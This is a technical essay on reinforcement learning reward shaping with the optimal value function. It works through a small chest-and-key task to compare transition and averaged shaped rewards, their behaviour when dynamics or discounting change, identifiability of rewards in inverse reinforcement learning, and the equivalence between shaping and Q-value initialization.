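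Pan and Schölkopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, explain this difference with a lottery. Two people buy tickets and only one of them wins, although both made equally good decisions. They split the return of any trajectory into what one could expect at the start, the effect of the agent's actions and the effect of chance. For an optimal policy, this becomes

original return = V*(s₀) + discounted sum of A* + discounted sum of luck

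The luck at each step is the transition form minus the averaged form, or R(s,a,s') + γV*(s') − Q*(s,a). Pan and Schölkopf assume that rewards depend only on the state and action, so in their version luck comes only from the value of the next state. They treat chance as the moves of an imaginary second agent called "nature", and show that the luck term is nature's advantage function. In the chest task, the return of 17 is made up of 8 from the value of the starting state, 0 from the agent's decisions and 9 from luck. The return of 15.3 is made up of 8 from the starting state, −0.8 from decisions and 8.1 from luck, which is discounted by one more step.

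Luck averages to zero at every step, whatever the agent does. The expected return of a policy is therefore V*(s₀) plus its expected discounted sum of advantages, so averaging out luck does not change how any two policies compare. Pan and Schölkopf note that this formula is a special case of a 2002 lemma by Kakade and Langford, which relates the values of any two policies.

The negative of the averaged form is regret, the expected return that an agent gives up through its decisions. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) uses regret to model how people choose between two clips of behaviour. It first defines regret for tasks without chance, as the negative of the summed transition form, mostly without discounting. In tasks with chance, the paper notes, this definition can give an optimal clip more regret than a suboptimal one.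 In the table, for example, the optimal but unlucky trajectory scores −9 and the lucky one with a mistake scores 7.3. Removing the luck term fixes this and leaves the averaged form. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either by the quality of decisions or by outcomes, and they suggest the first definition for people who judge by outcomes.

The averaged form doesn't distinguish good outcomes from bad ones. It is the same for a chest that always contains 10, one that contains 20 half the time and one that contains 200 one time in twenty. It would also be the same if "empty" gave a reward of 20 and "treasure" gave nothing. The transition form distinguishes all of these. For example, opening the chest with the rare large prize earns 190 or −10. Averaging can therefore remove differences between returns that shaping preserves. In the chest task, it turns returns of 17 and −1 into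 zeros. No potential could do this, because shaping changes both returns by the same amount.

### What survives which change

Knowing only the best policy tells you less about the rewards than knowing the return of every trajectory. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse and colleagues make such comparisons precise by asking, for each object computed from a reward function, which changes to the rewards leave it the same. The fewer such changes there are, the more the object reveals about the rewards.

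The two forms of the V*-shaped reward differ by one such change. Shaping alone gives the transition form, and redistributing that reward among an action's possible next states gives the averaged form. The table covers shaping, redistribution, and scaling, which multiplies all rewards by the same positive number. It omits rewards for steps the agent can never take.

| Object | Same after shaping? | Same after redistribution? | Same after scaling? |
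|---|---|---|---|
| Q* | no | yes | no |
| A* | yes | yes | no |
| Ranking of all policies | yes | yes | yes |
| Set of optimal policies | yes | yes | yes |
| Returns of complete trajectories | only if Φ is 0 in every starting state | no | no |
| Ranking of lotteries over complete trajectories | only if Φ is equal in all starting states | no | yes |
| Ranking of unfinished trajectories | no | no | yes |

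The first four objects are ordered from most to least informative about the reward. If the dynamics and γ are known, each determines the next. Q* and the returns of trajectories can't be ordered this way, because each reveals something the other does not. Redistribution changes returns but not Q*, while shaping with a potential that is zero at the start changes Q* but not returns. Skalse and colleagues conclude that combining two such sources would narrow down the rewards further than either alone.

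Many changes that do not appear in the table leave the optimal policies the same. One is an extra penalty of 0.5 for wandering in the original chest task. Without the penalty, wandering once before fetching the key gives a return of 7.2, and waiting once before opening the chest gives 7.1. With the penalty, wandering once gives 6.7, so the order of these two suboptimal behaviours is reversed.

An agent that makes mistakes can therefore reveal more about the rewards than a perfect one. A Boltzmann-rational agent chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(βA*), where a higher β makes mistakes rarer. With β = 1, such an agent in "no key" fetches the key about 69% of the time and wanders about 31% of the time. The logarithm of the ratio between these frequencies is 0.8, which equals the expected return the agent loses by wandering once and then acting optimally. Skalse and colleagues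 prove that for a known β, this agent's policy determines the rewards up to shaping and redistribution, just as A* does. But even endless observation in this task would not show whether the chest always contains 10 or contains 20 half the time.

An agent's ranking of lotteries is the closest match to what economists call preferences. A lottery here is any probability distribution over complete trajectories, whether or not a policy could produce it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that an agent's preferences between lotteries determine its utilities up to a positive scale factor and an added constant. Skalse and colleagues apply this result to rewards by treating the return as the utility. Shaping with a potential that is the same in all starting states only adds a constant to the return. If a task always starts in the same state, V* meets this condition, and the transition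 form expresses the same preferences between lotteries as the original rewards. This matters for any account that defines an agent's values over whole trajectories.

The averaged form does not preserve these preferences. Under the original rewards, finding the prize for certain is better than finding nothing for certain, but under the averaged form the two are equal. Averaging still preserves the ranking of policies, because it preserves every comparison between lotteries that policies can produce under the given dynamics. No policy can produce either of these two lotteries, since every policy that opens the chest gets the prize half the time.

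The 2022 paper left open exactly which changes preserve the ranking of policies. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate prove that two reward functions rank all policies the same way if and only if they differ by shaping, redistribution and positive scaling. They use this result to measure how far apart two reward functions are. One way is to shape each with the value function of a fixed policy, average over next states, and divide the result by its overall size to remove differences of scale. The ordinary distance between the two results is zero exactly when the rankings agree, and a small distance limits how much an agent can lose by optimising one reward function instead of the other.

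This method resembles the averaged form, but V* cannot replace the fixed policy's values. Skalse and Abate require the first step to be linear, so negating every reward must negate the result. A* is never positive for any reward function, so it can't meet this requirement unless it is zero everywhere.

### The end of an episode

The telescoping sum also shows why a potential has to be zero in the end states. Otherwise the term γⁿΦ(sₙ) is left over, and the agent's actions affect its value by influencing which end state the agent reaches and when.

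Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two end states. From a state with a potential of 0, one action leads to the first end state for a reward of 0, and another leads to the second for a reward of 100. Suppose the first end state has a potential of 1,000 and the second has a potential of 10. With γ = 0.9, the shaped rewards are

first end state: 0 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 900

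second end state: 100 + 0.9 × 10 = 109

The agent now prefers the worse ending for any γ above 10/99, or about 0.1. If both end states have a potential of 0, the rewards are 0 and 100 again.

This doesn't contradict the theorem for endless tasks. If the agent stayed in the first end state forever and shaping continued, each further step would give 0.9 × 1,000 − 1,000 = −100. The discounted sum of these penalties is −1,000 on arrival, or −900 one step earlier, which exactly cancels the gain of 900. When the episode ends on arrival, the agent keeps the gain because it never receives the penalties.

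Grześ had earlier proposed leaving the last step unshaped, but he later pointed out that this only moves the problem back a step. Suppose the potentials of 1,000 and 10 belong to two intermediate states, the first leading to the worse ending and the second to the better one. If the last step is unshaped, the path to the worse ending returns 900 and the path to the better one returns 9 + 0.9 × 100 = 99. If the last step is shaped and the potential at the end is 0, that step subtracts the 1,000 or the 10, and the returns are 0 and 90, the same as without shaping.

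The condition also applies when a time limit cuts an episode short. Grześ notes that the same state can be the last one in one trajectory and an ordinary one in another, and that the potential has to be zero only where the trajectory stops. V* is zero in true end states, but a time limit can stop the agent in other states. Suppose the chest task ends after one step. Wandering is then best, because fetching the key costs 1 and leaves no time to open the chest. But if the rewards are shaped with V* from the task without a time limit, they are 0 for fetching and −0.8 for wandering, which makes fetching best. Setting the potential of the last state to 0 changes them to −1 − 8 = −9 and 0 − 8 = −8, and wandering is best again.

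The leftover term can be useful, for example when the time limit is only a convenience during training and the agent will later have time to open the chest. The agent should then fetch the key, and the rewards of 0 and −0.8 correctly favour this. Bahrpeyma describes a planning method by Eck and colleagues that uses potentials this way, to give guidance about rewards beyond the point where the planner stops looking ahead. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) also keeps non-zero potentials at the end of episodes. In a task where only the goal gives a reward, setting them to zero would give every episode that misses the goal the same return, however close the agent came. Keeping them loses the guarantee that the optimal policy stays the same.

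Giving every end state the same non-zero potential is safe only in special cases. If there is no discounting and every episode is certain to end, it adds the same constant to every return. With discounting, the amount added depends on when the episode ends, which the agent can influence. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9, and an agent can either quit in one step for a reward of 0 or take two steps to reach an ending with a reward of 5. With a potential of 100 at both endings and 0 elsewhere, quitting returns 90 and finishing the task returns 4.5 + 81 = 85.5, so the shaped reward favors quitting even though finishing earns more under the original reward.

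Even when the potential is zero at every ending, single shaped rewards can look wrong. *Reward Machines* (2020), a paper on exploiting the structure of reward functions, describes an agent that has to get coffee and fails if it breaks a decoration. Because the potentials before the end are negative, breaking a decoration earns a shaped reward of 0.9 before the agent has the coffee and 1.0 afterwards. Before the agent has the coffee, breaking a decoration is no better than doing nothing forever, which earns 0.09 per step, for a discounted return of 0.9. Shaping has raised both returns by the same amount. If the potential were V*, breaking a decoration would earn a negative reward whenever the agent still had something to gain, because the agent would lose the value of its current state.

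Bahrpeyma warns that learning the potential from data does not guarantee a value of zero in the end states, so designers have to impose this condition explicitly. Otherwise, even if a network estimates V* almost perfectly, its errors in the end states could make the shaped reward favour one ending over another.

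## What happens when the environment or the discount changes

The original reward and both forms of the V*-shaped reward have the same optimal policies as long as the environment and the discount factor stay fixed. If either changes, their optimal policies can differ. To test this, we can calculate the shaped rewards in the original chest task, change the task without recalculating them, and see which behaviour is now optimal under them.

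### Moving the treasure

Suppose someone takes the treasure out of the chest and leaves it in the open. Wandering in "no key" now leads straight to "treasure", and opening the chest leads to "empty". To cover these new steps, let the original reward be 10 for any step that ends in "treasure", −1 for fetching the key and 0 for everything else. The agent should now wander, for a return of 10, because fetching the key gives a reward of −1 and no longer leads to "treasure".

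The shaped rewards still use the old V*, which is 8 for "no key" and 10 for "key":

| | Original reward | Transition form | Averaged form |
|---|---|---|---|
| wander, reach the treasure | 10 | 10 + 0 − 8 = 2 | −0.8 |
| fetch | −1 | −1 + 9 − 8 = 0 | 0 |
| open, find nothing | 0 | 0 + 0 − 10 = −10 | 0 |
| wait | 0 | 0 + 9 − 10 = −1 | −1 |
| Return for wandering | 10 | 2 | −0.8 |
| Return for fetching and opening | −1 | −9 | 0 |

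The transition form still favours wandering. Any function of the state is a valid potential under any dynamics, so the old V* remains valid even though it is not the optimal value function of the changed task, where "no key" is worth 10 and "key" is worth 0. Shaping with it still lowers every return from "no key" by 8, from 10 to 2 and from −1 to −9.

The averaged form makes the agent fetch the key and open an empty chest, for a true return of −1 instead of 10. It has only one number for each state and action, computed from the old dynamics. The −0.8 for wandering came from 0 + 0.9 × 8 − 8, where the first 8 is the value of still being in "no key" after the step. Wandering no longer leads to "no key", but the number stays the same. The 0 for opening the chest also still includes the prize of 10, which is gone.

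Both tasks are deterministic, so before the change the two forms gave the same reward for every possible transition and differed only on impossible ones. The averaged form is a redistribution of the transition form. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* notes that redistribution can change the reward for an impossible transition arbitrarily, because that transition has no weight in the average. This does no harm unless new dynamics make the transition possible.

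The failure comes from the averaging, not from the choice of V*. If we average the original reward under the old dynamics, opening the chest is worth 10 and wandering 0, whatever they now lead to, and the agent again goes for the key. Averaging the transition form under the new dynamics gives the correct rewards of 2, 0, −10 and −1. Shaping does make averaging more dangerous, because a reward that depends only on the state and action loses nothing when we average it, but its shaped version also depends on the next state.

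The transition form does lose its main convenience, which is that an agent can act optimally by looking only at the next reward. Suppose that the chest is empty but wandering leads nowhere, as before. Wandering forever is then best. In the transition form it costs 0.8 per step, for a return of −8, while fetching the key gives 0 now and then a loss worth −10, for a return of −9. An agent that plans ahead wanders, but one that looks only at the next reward fetches the key. (An agent that goes on learning after the change can find new values, which is a separate matter.)

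### Changing the discount

If the treasure is back in the chest and γ is 0, the agent cares only about its next reward. It wanders under the original reward but fetches the key under either form of the shaped reward calculated with γ = 0.9. Wandering is now the right choice, so this time the transition form fails too.

The shaping terms cancel only if the agent discounts by the same factor that the designer used in the shaping. Suppose the designer used γ and the agent uses γ₂. Each arrival in a state s' adds γV*(s') to the agent's return, and the next step takes away only γ₂V*(s'). Relative to the original reward, the agent therefore receives an extra

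(γ − γ₂)V*(s')

for every arrival. When γ₂ is 0, this is 9 for reaching "key" and 7.2 for staying in "no key". The difference of 1.8 is larger than the cost of 1 for fetching the key, and the preference reverses.

With the shaped reward, the discount factor no longer affects the optimal policy. The highest expected shaped reward in every state is zero, so an agent does best by always taking an action with zero expected reward, whatever its discount factor. With the original reward, fetching the key and opening the chest returns −1 + 10γ, so the agent should stop fetching the key when γ falls below 0.1. The shaped reward still favors fetching it because the shaping was computed with the original discount factor.

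A designer who stores R and V* separately can avoid the problem by shaping again with the new discount factor. With γ = 0, fetching gives −1 − 8 = −9 and wandering gives 0 − 8 = −8, which correctly ranks wandering above fetching. The danger is greater for someone who has only the shaped rewards or has to infer them from an agent's behavior.

### Entangled rewards

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour. One reason to learn the reward instead of just copying the behaviour is to train an agent for an environment where the old behaviour would fail. In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) found that a natural method for learning rewards produces the averaged form, which is unsuited to training in a new environment.

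Their method assumes an expert that is slightly random. Besides its reward, the expert gets a bonus for the entropy of its policy, which measures how evenly it spreads its choices. Its optimal policy then takes each action with a probability equal to the exponential of the action's advantage, if the bonus has a weight of 1. (The values here include future bonuses, and people call them "soft" values.) The method trains a classifier to tell the expert's steps from those of a learner, and trains the learner to fool it. The classifier estimates the probability that a step came from the expert as

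exp f(s,a) / (exp f(s,a) + π(a|s))

where π is the learner's policy and f is a function the classifier has to learn. When the learner matches the expert, the classifier can do no better than one half. Then exp f equals the expert's policy, so f is the logarithm of that policy, which is the soft advantage. Fu and colleagues call this a "heavily entangled" reward, because it judges each action by what was optimal in the training environment.

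Their proof contains a small example of the problem. From a state S, action a leads to state A and action b leads to state B. The agent collects 1 when it returns to S from A and −1 when it returns from B, and there is no discounting. Shaping with potentials of 1 for A and −1 for B moves these rewards one step earlier, so action a earns 1, action b earns −1, and both returns earn 0. If the two actions then swap destinations, an agent with these fixed rewards keeps taking action a and goes to B every time. *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble* (2022) makes the same point, that a shaped reward written as a function of state and action contains the old transition function, which may not match the new one.

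Fu and colleagues proposed learning rewards that depend only on the current state, and gave two theorems in support. The first assumes that the true reward depends only on the state and that all states are linked, either directly or through a chain. Two states are directly linked if the agent can reach both from some third state in one step. Under these assumptions, a state-only reward that produces the expert's policy in one environment produces the right policy in every environment. In outline, the proof starts from the fact that the learned reward must be the true one plus γE[Φ(s')] − Φ(s) for some potential Φ. Neither reward depends on the action, so this extra term can't either, and all the states the agent can reach from s in one step must have the same potential. Since all states are linked, the potential is the same everywhere, and the two rewards differ only by a constant.

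The second theorem is the converse, that a reward with the right optimal policy under all dynamics must depend only on the state. As stated, the theorem includes rewards that depend on the next state, and it is false for those. The transition form is a counterexample because adding γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to a state-only reward preserves the optimal policy under all dynamics. In the example with A and B, the transition form gives −1 for any step from S to B, whichever action leads there, so the agent changes its action after the swap. The proof covers only rewards that depend on a state and an action, and the theorem holds for those. If all actions in an environment lead to the same place, an agent with a state-only reward is indifferent between them, and any reward for a particular action would break the tie.

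In the improved algorithm, f becomes g(s) + γh(s') − h(s), where g and h are separate functions. If the environment is deterministic, all states are linked and the true reward depends only on the state, then g converges to the true reward and h to the optimal value function, each up to a constant. In that case, f is the transition form of the V*-shaped reward. Fu and colleagues discard h and transfer only g to the new environment, although f would also have given the right policy there if the discount stayed the same.

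In randomly generated environments with 16 states, the state-only version recovered the true reward and behaved optimally after a change of dynamics. The version that could also use actions recovered a shaped advantage and did only slightly better than random behaviour. Two larger tests used simulated bodies. In one, a point had to reach a goal in a maze after a wall had moved. In the other, a four-legged "ant" had to run with two of its legs shrunken and useless. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports these average scores over five runs, where higher is better:

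| What the new agent received | Maze | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |
| Learned reward, state only | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| Learned reward, state and action | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| Copy of the old behaviour | −29.9 | −58.8 |

In the maze, the agent with the state-and-action reward tried to take its old path, which the wall now blocked. It did about as badly as an agent that simply copied the old behaviour, as expected if its reward was an advantage function. The state-only reward nearly matched the true reward in the maze but reached less than half the true reward's score with the ant. Restricting the reward to states did not help an older method that compares whole trajectories, which scored about −40 in the maze with or without the restriction. The restriction also lowered the score when the environment stayed the same. On a simulated running task called Half-Cheetah, the state-only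 version scored 892 and the unrestricted one 1,840.

### One behaviour, many rewards

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly how much an agent's behaviour reveals. They also assume an agent with an entropy bonus, since without one the behaviour shows little more than which action is best. A constant reward, for example, is then consistent with any behaviour. Let λ be the weight of the bonus and π the agent's policy. For any function v of the state, there is exactly one reward for which π is optimal and v is the optimal value function:

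f(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s')]

The first term is the soft advantage, and the other two are shaping with −v as the potential. The formula therefore reverses V*-shaping, except that we are free to choose V*. Counting the unknowns gives the same result. With n states and k actions there are nk rewards, but the probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, and the n missing numbers are the values of the states.

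An agent in the original chest task with λ = 1 and γ = 0.9 fetches the key 69% of the time when it doesn't have it, and opens the chest 73% of the time when it does. Each row of the table starts from a different choice of v and lists the only rewards that fit both the behaviour and those values. The last column shows how often the same agent would fetch the key if γ were 0.

| Values of "no key" and "key" | fetch | wander | open | wait | Fetches if γ = 0 |
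|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 10 | −1.37 | −0.37 | 9.69 | −0.31 | 27% |
| 0 and 0 | −0.37 | −1.17 | −0.31 | −1.31 | 69% |
| 8 and 0 | 7.63 | −0.37 | −0.31 | −1.31 | over 99.9% |
| −2 and −1.11 | −1.37 | −1.37 | −1.42 | −1.42 | 50% |
| 11.71 and 13.13 | −0.48 | 0 | 12.82 | 0 | 38% |

In the first row, the agent fetches the key to get the treasure. In the third, it gets a large reward for fetching the key and almost nothing from the chest. We cannot distinguish these two cases by watching the agent in this task, however long we watch. The second row is the soft version of the averaged form and describes an agent that places no value on the future. Cao and colleagues point out that maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a popular family of methods, in effect sets v to a constant and so implicitly treats the agent as short-sighted.

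Economists have long faced the same problem in dynamic discrete choice, which estimates people's preferences from a series of decisions. The survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers this field together with inverse reinforcement learning. Economists need the preferences themselves because people change their behaviour when a policy changes, so a rule fitted to past behaviour can fail. They call this the Lucas critique. Behaviour determines rewards only up to a potential, a result that *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) traces to work by Magnac and Thesmar in 2002.

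*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves this result for very general sets of states and actions, including continuous ones, but the ambiguity remains. Two rewards produce the same behaviour over a fixed number of steps exactly when they differ only by shaping and by changes to steps that have probability zero. The second kind of difference matters for the moved treasure, because nothing the agent does while the chest is full reveals its reward for reaching "empty".

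*Recovering Hidden Reward in Diffusion-Based Policies* (2026) finds the same limit for policies that generate actions with a diffusion model, a type of neural network best known for producing images. The learned function ranks the actions within each state correctly but differs from Q* by an unknown amount in each state. Such an offset can do harm, because adding a function of the state to the reward is not the same as shaping. If we use Q* as the reward in the original chest task, opening the chest gives 10 once and waiting gives 9 at every step. The agent then waits forever, because waiting has a return of 90. Subtracting exactly V*(s) in each state prevents this.

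### Restrictions on the form of the reward

One way to choose a single reward is to assume that it depends only on the state. Cao and colleagues give the exact conditions for such a reward. Some behaviour fits no state-only reward, because the same values would have to explain the choice between every pair of actions in every state. Even when one fits, it may not be unique. Cao and colleagues found the condition of Fu and colleagues too vague about actions, because all states can be linked in an environment with a single action, where watching the agent reveals nothing about its reward. If the dynamics are deterministic, or the agent has enough different actions to control where it goes next, the state-only reward is unique up to a constant exactly when all states are linked.

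The squares of a chessboard fail this test if every move goes to a square of the other colour. With γ = 0.9, adding 9 to the reward of every white square and subtracting 10 from the reward of every black square changes no decision. The 9 gained on a white square cancels the 10 lost on the next step, which discounting reduces to 9. If the agent can also stay in place, the links connect both colours and the ambiguity disappears.

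All the states of the chest task except "empty", which the agent never reaches, are linked. If the reward in "treasure" is 0, the fourth row of the table is therefore the only state-only reward that fits the behaviour. An agent with this reward dislikes every step before the end and just wants to finish. If the agent's real reward is the one in the first row, restricting the choice to state-only rewards has picked out the wrong one. The restriction guarantees the right reward only if the real reward depends on the state alone, and whether that assumption can be justified philosophically is a separate question.

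Other restrictions select other rewards. Economists often fix the reward of one reference action in each state, and setting the rewards for wandering and waiting to 0 gives the fifth row. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) looks for rewards that are sparse (mostly zero) or low-rank (generated by a few underlying patterns). Sparsity alone does not determine the reward in the chest task, because the fifth row has two zeros, but so does the reward with 0 for fetching and opening, −1.11 for wandering and −1.28 for waiting, which looks much like the V*-shaped reward. Assuming sparsity would be more useful in a larger task, where the real reward may be far sparser than any shaped version.

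### A second environment or a second discount

Watching the agent under different conditions requires no assumption about the form of the reward, except that it stays the same. The five candidates in the chest table predict different behaviour at γ = 0, so observing the agent there is enough to recover the rewards. Suppose we see it fetch the key only 27% of the time. The logarithm of the ratio between fetching and wandering is then −1, which equals the difference between their immediate rewards. At γ = 0.9, the logarithm was 0.8, the sum of this reward difference and 0.9 times the difference in value between "key" and "no key". Having the key must therefore be worth (0.8 + 1)/0.9 = 2 more than not having it. The same calculation for opening and waiting gives "key" a value of 10, so "no key" is worth 8, and the formula then gives the rewards in the first row.

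Cao and colleagues prove that two environments or two discount factors determine the reward up to a constant if the pair is "value-distinguishing". Write E₁ and E₂ for the averages over next states in the two settings. The condition is that the equation

v₁(s) − γ₁E₁[v₁(s')] = v₂(s) − γ₂E₂[v₂(s')] for every state and action

has no solution in which both v₁ and v₂ vary between states. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains this in terms of potentials. If one potential in the first environment and another in the second turn the original reward into the same new reward, then that new reward explains the behaviour in both, and nobody can rule it out.

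The same equation determines whether the averaged form stays equivalent to the original reward when the environment changes. Suppose a reward that depends only on the state and action is shaped with V* and averaged under the old dynamics. The result is equivalent to the original reward in the new environment only if some potential there produces the same averaged shaping terms, which means the equation has a solution with V* as v₁. No such solution exists if the two environments are value-distinguishing and V* is not constant. A change that would let an observer identify the reward therefore also breaks the equivalence between the old advantages and the reward.

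To test the theorem, Cao and colleagues generated a task with 10 states and 5 actions and tried to recover its rewards from six random starting points. Given only the optimal policy for γ = 0.95, the algorithm reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly but found the wrong rewards. When they added the optimal policy for γ = 0.25, it consistently found the right rewards up to a constant, with errors about a tenth as large.

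In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) turned the condition into one that a computer can easily check. They put the transition probabilities and discount factors of both settings into a matrix and prove that the reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the matrix's rank is one less than twice the number of states. The condition held in all 100 of their random tasks with 18 states, and also in a grid of 100 squares where the two settings differed only in the amount of noise in the agent's movements. They also found that watching an agent under two discount factors in one environment identifies an arbitrary reward exactly when watching it under one discount factor identifies a state-only reward, if such a reward exists.

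These theorems assume that the reward for a state and action is the same in both environments. This rules out a reward of 10 for reaching the treasure by any route, because moving the treasure changes which action earns the reward. To apply the theorems, one would first have to attach the reward to being in the state "treasure".

### When more observation does not help

Some differences between rewards can't be detected however many environments one observes. Rolland and colleagues prove this for any task with an exogenous variable, one the agent can't affect, such as the weather. An agent that enjoys sunshine behaves exactly like one that doesn't, because neither can change the weather. Knowing more about the form of the reward can help. In a model of a firm's investment with 400 states and random shocks to productivity, the matrix had a rank of 552, but identification required 799. Once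 the researchers assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities (sales, remaining capital and investment), they could recover it exactly.

Whether a learned reward works in a new environment also depends on where it was learned. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) compares two small grids with the same kinds of squares in different layouts. Unlimited feedback in the first grid yields a reward that works in both, while feedback in the second leaves an ambiguity that can cause failures in the first. However, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves for a wide class of models of behaviour that a reward learned in one environment may have the wrong optimal policies in another, even if the dynamics differ in only one state.

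The same work proves a similar result for discount factors, as long as the agent's actions affect where it goes. Under a new discount factor γ₂, shaping adds an extra reward of (γ − γ₂)Φ(s'), which can outweigh the original reward because Φ can be arbitrarily large. Two rewards that explain the same behaviour equally well under the old discount factor can therefore lead to nearly opposite behaviour under the new one.

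Even when two environments are enough to identify the reward in theory, small errors in the data can produce a reward that works poorly in a new environment. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with two states, two actions and γ = 0.9 that passes the rank test. The learned reward makes the observed experts approximately optimal, but an agent trained on it in a third environment gets a return about 4.8 below the best possible. When the data are imperfect, the environments must therefore also differ enough that small errors in the observed behaviour do not cause large errors in the reward.

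One can sometimes predict behaviour in a new environment without identifying the reward. Rolland and colleagues prove that this is possible exactly when watching an expert in the new environment would reveal nothing further about the reward. They tested this on a grid of 400 states where wind pushed the agent. Observing experts under four distributions of wind was enough to train an optimal agent for a new distribution, although the reward remained ambiguous. How the reward depends on the wind itself stays unknown, but this doesn't affect the agent's behaviour unless it gains some control over the wind.

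## Rewards and initial expectations in a learning agent

An agent that keeps learning can discover that someone has emptied the chest and correct its values. Its designer can set both the rewards it will receive and the values it starts with. For a large family of learning methods, adding a potential to the starting values has exactly the same effect as using that potential to shape the rewards.

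### Two learners with the same updates

Q-learning, the best-known method of this family, keeps a table with one estimate Q(s,a) for each action in each state. When the agent takes action a in state s, receives a reward r and arrives in s', it changes the estimate as follows:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [ r + γ max over a' of Q(s',a') − Q(s,a) ]

The term in brackets measures the error in the old estimate, using the reward and the value of the next state. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of this error the agent corrects in each update.

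*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares two Q-learners. One starts from some table Q₀ and receives rewards shaped with Φ. The other receives the original rewards but starts from Q₀(s,a) + Φ(s). If both have the same experiences, each update changes both tables by the same amount.

Take the original chest task with Φ = V*, a learning rate of 1 and Q₀ = 0. The shaped learner starts with 0 everywhere, and the primed learner starts with 8 for both actions in "no key" and 10 for both actions in "key". Suppose that each of them wanders, fetches the key, waits and then opens the chest:

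| Action | Shaped learner's estimate | Primed learner's estimate | Change in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| wander | 0 → −0.8 | 8 → 0 + 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 | −0.8 |
| fetch | 0 → 0 | 8 → −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8 | 0 |
| wait | 0 → −1 | 10 → 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 | −1 |
| open | 0 → 0 | 10 → 10 | 0 |

After one episode, the shaped learner's table is A* and the primed learner's table is Q*. A learner that starts from 0 with the original rewards can do much worse. Suppose it always takes the action with the highest estimate and happens to fetch the key first. It lowers its estimate for fetching to −1, because its estimates for the actions that follow are still 0. It may then open the chest and collect 10, but in the next episode wandering still has an estimate of 0, so it wanders forever.

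Wiewiora's proof is by induction. Suppose that the updates so far have changed both tables by the same amounts, Δ(s,a). The shaped learner's next error is

r + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + γ max over a' of [ Q₀(s',a') + Δ(s',a') ] − Q₀(s,a) − Δ(s,a)

and the primed learner's next error is

r + γ max over a' of [ Q₀(s',a') + Φ(s') + Δ(s',a') ] − Q₀(s,a) − Φ(s) − Δ(s,a)

As in the earlier proof that shaping is safe, Φ(s') can be moved outside the maximum, where it becomes γΦ(s'). This makes the two errors identical, so the next update also changes both tables by the same amount. Every Δ is 0 before the first update, so the claim holds from the start. The proof works for any learning rate and for actions with random results, but it requires Φ to be 0 in end states, where a Q-learner has no estimates that a designer could raise.

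The two tables always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state. Wiewiora calls a rule for choosing actions "advantage-based" if it depends only on the differences between the estimates in a state. Examples are always taking the best action, taking the best action except for an occasional random one (ε-greedy), and Boltzmann choice, described earlier. After wandering once, a Boltzmann learner is just as likely to fetch the key next with estimates of 0 and −0.8 as with 8 and 7.2, because both pairs differ by 0.8. With an advantage-based rule, the two learners have the same chance of taking each action at every step, so any given history of learning is as likely for one as for the other.

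Wiewiora extends the result to related methods such as Sarsa, which updates towards the value of the action the agent takes next instead of the value of the best action. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) repeats the proof for agents whose rewards, values and potentials also depend on a goal.

### V* as a reward and as an expectation

With Φ = V*, one learner has the value of 10 for holding the key in its reward function, and the other has it as an initial expectation. The learners stay indistinguishable even if the world changes, because the theorem requires only that they have the same experiences.

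Suppose that someone empties the chest after both have learned the task. The next time they open it, the primed learner gets 0 where it expected 10, and the shaped learner gets 0 + 0 − 10 = −10 where it expected 0. Both lower their estimate by 10. If they keep trying every action, their values settle as follows:

| | Shaped learner, before → after | Primed learner, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Value of "no key" | 0 → −8 | 8 → 0 |
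| Value of "key" | 0 → −10 | 10 → 0 |

The primed learner no longer expects 10. The shaped learner's reward function still contains the old 10, but a learned value of −10 now cancels it. Both learners give up on the key at the same moment, so we can't tell from their behaviour which began with a mistaken forecast and which has an odd reward function. This leaves open whether belief and desire are interchangeable in general.

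The two agents make the same mistakes with the same probability while learning. This equivalence is stronger than sharing an optimal policy, which would still allow them to make different mistakes.

### The temporal-difference error

Many learning methods keep a value V(s) for each state and update it with the temporal-difference error:

r + γV(s') − V(s)

This is the reward plus what the agent now predicts, minus what it predicted before the step. If V is V*, it is exactly the transition form of the V*-shaped reward. For any other V, it is the reward shaped with that V as the potential, as Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, point out. An agent that learns the chest task from scratch therefore passes through a series of shaped rewards:

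| Current values of "no key" and "key" | fetch | wander | open | wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | −1 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 0 and 10 | 8 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 8 and 10 | 0 | −0.8 | 0 | −1 |

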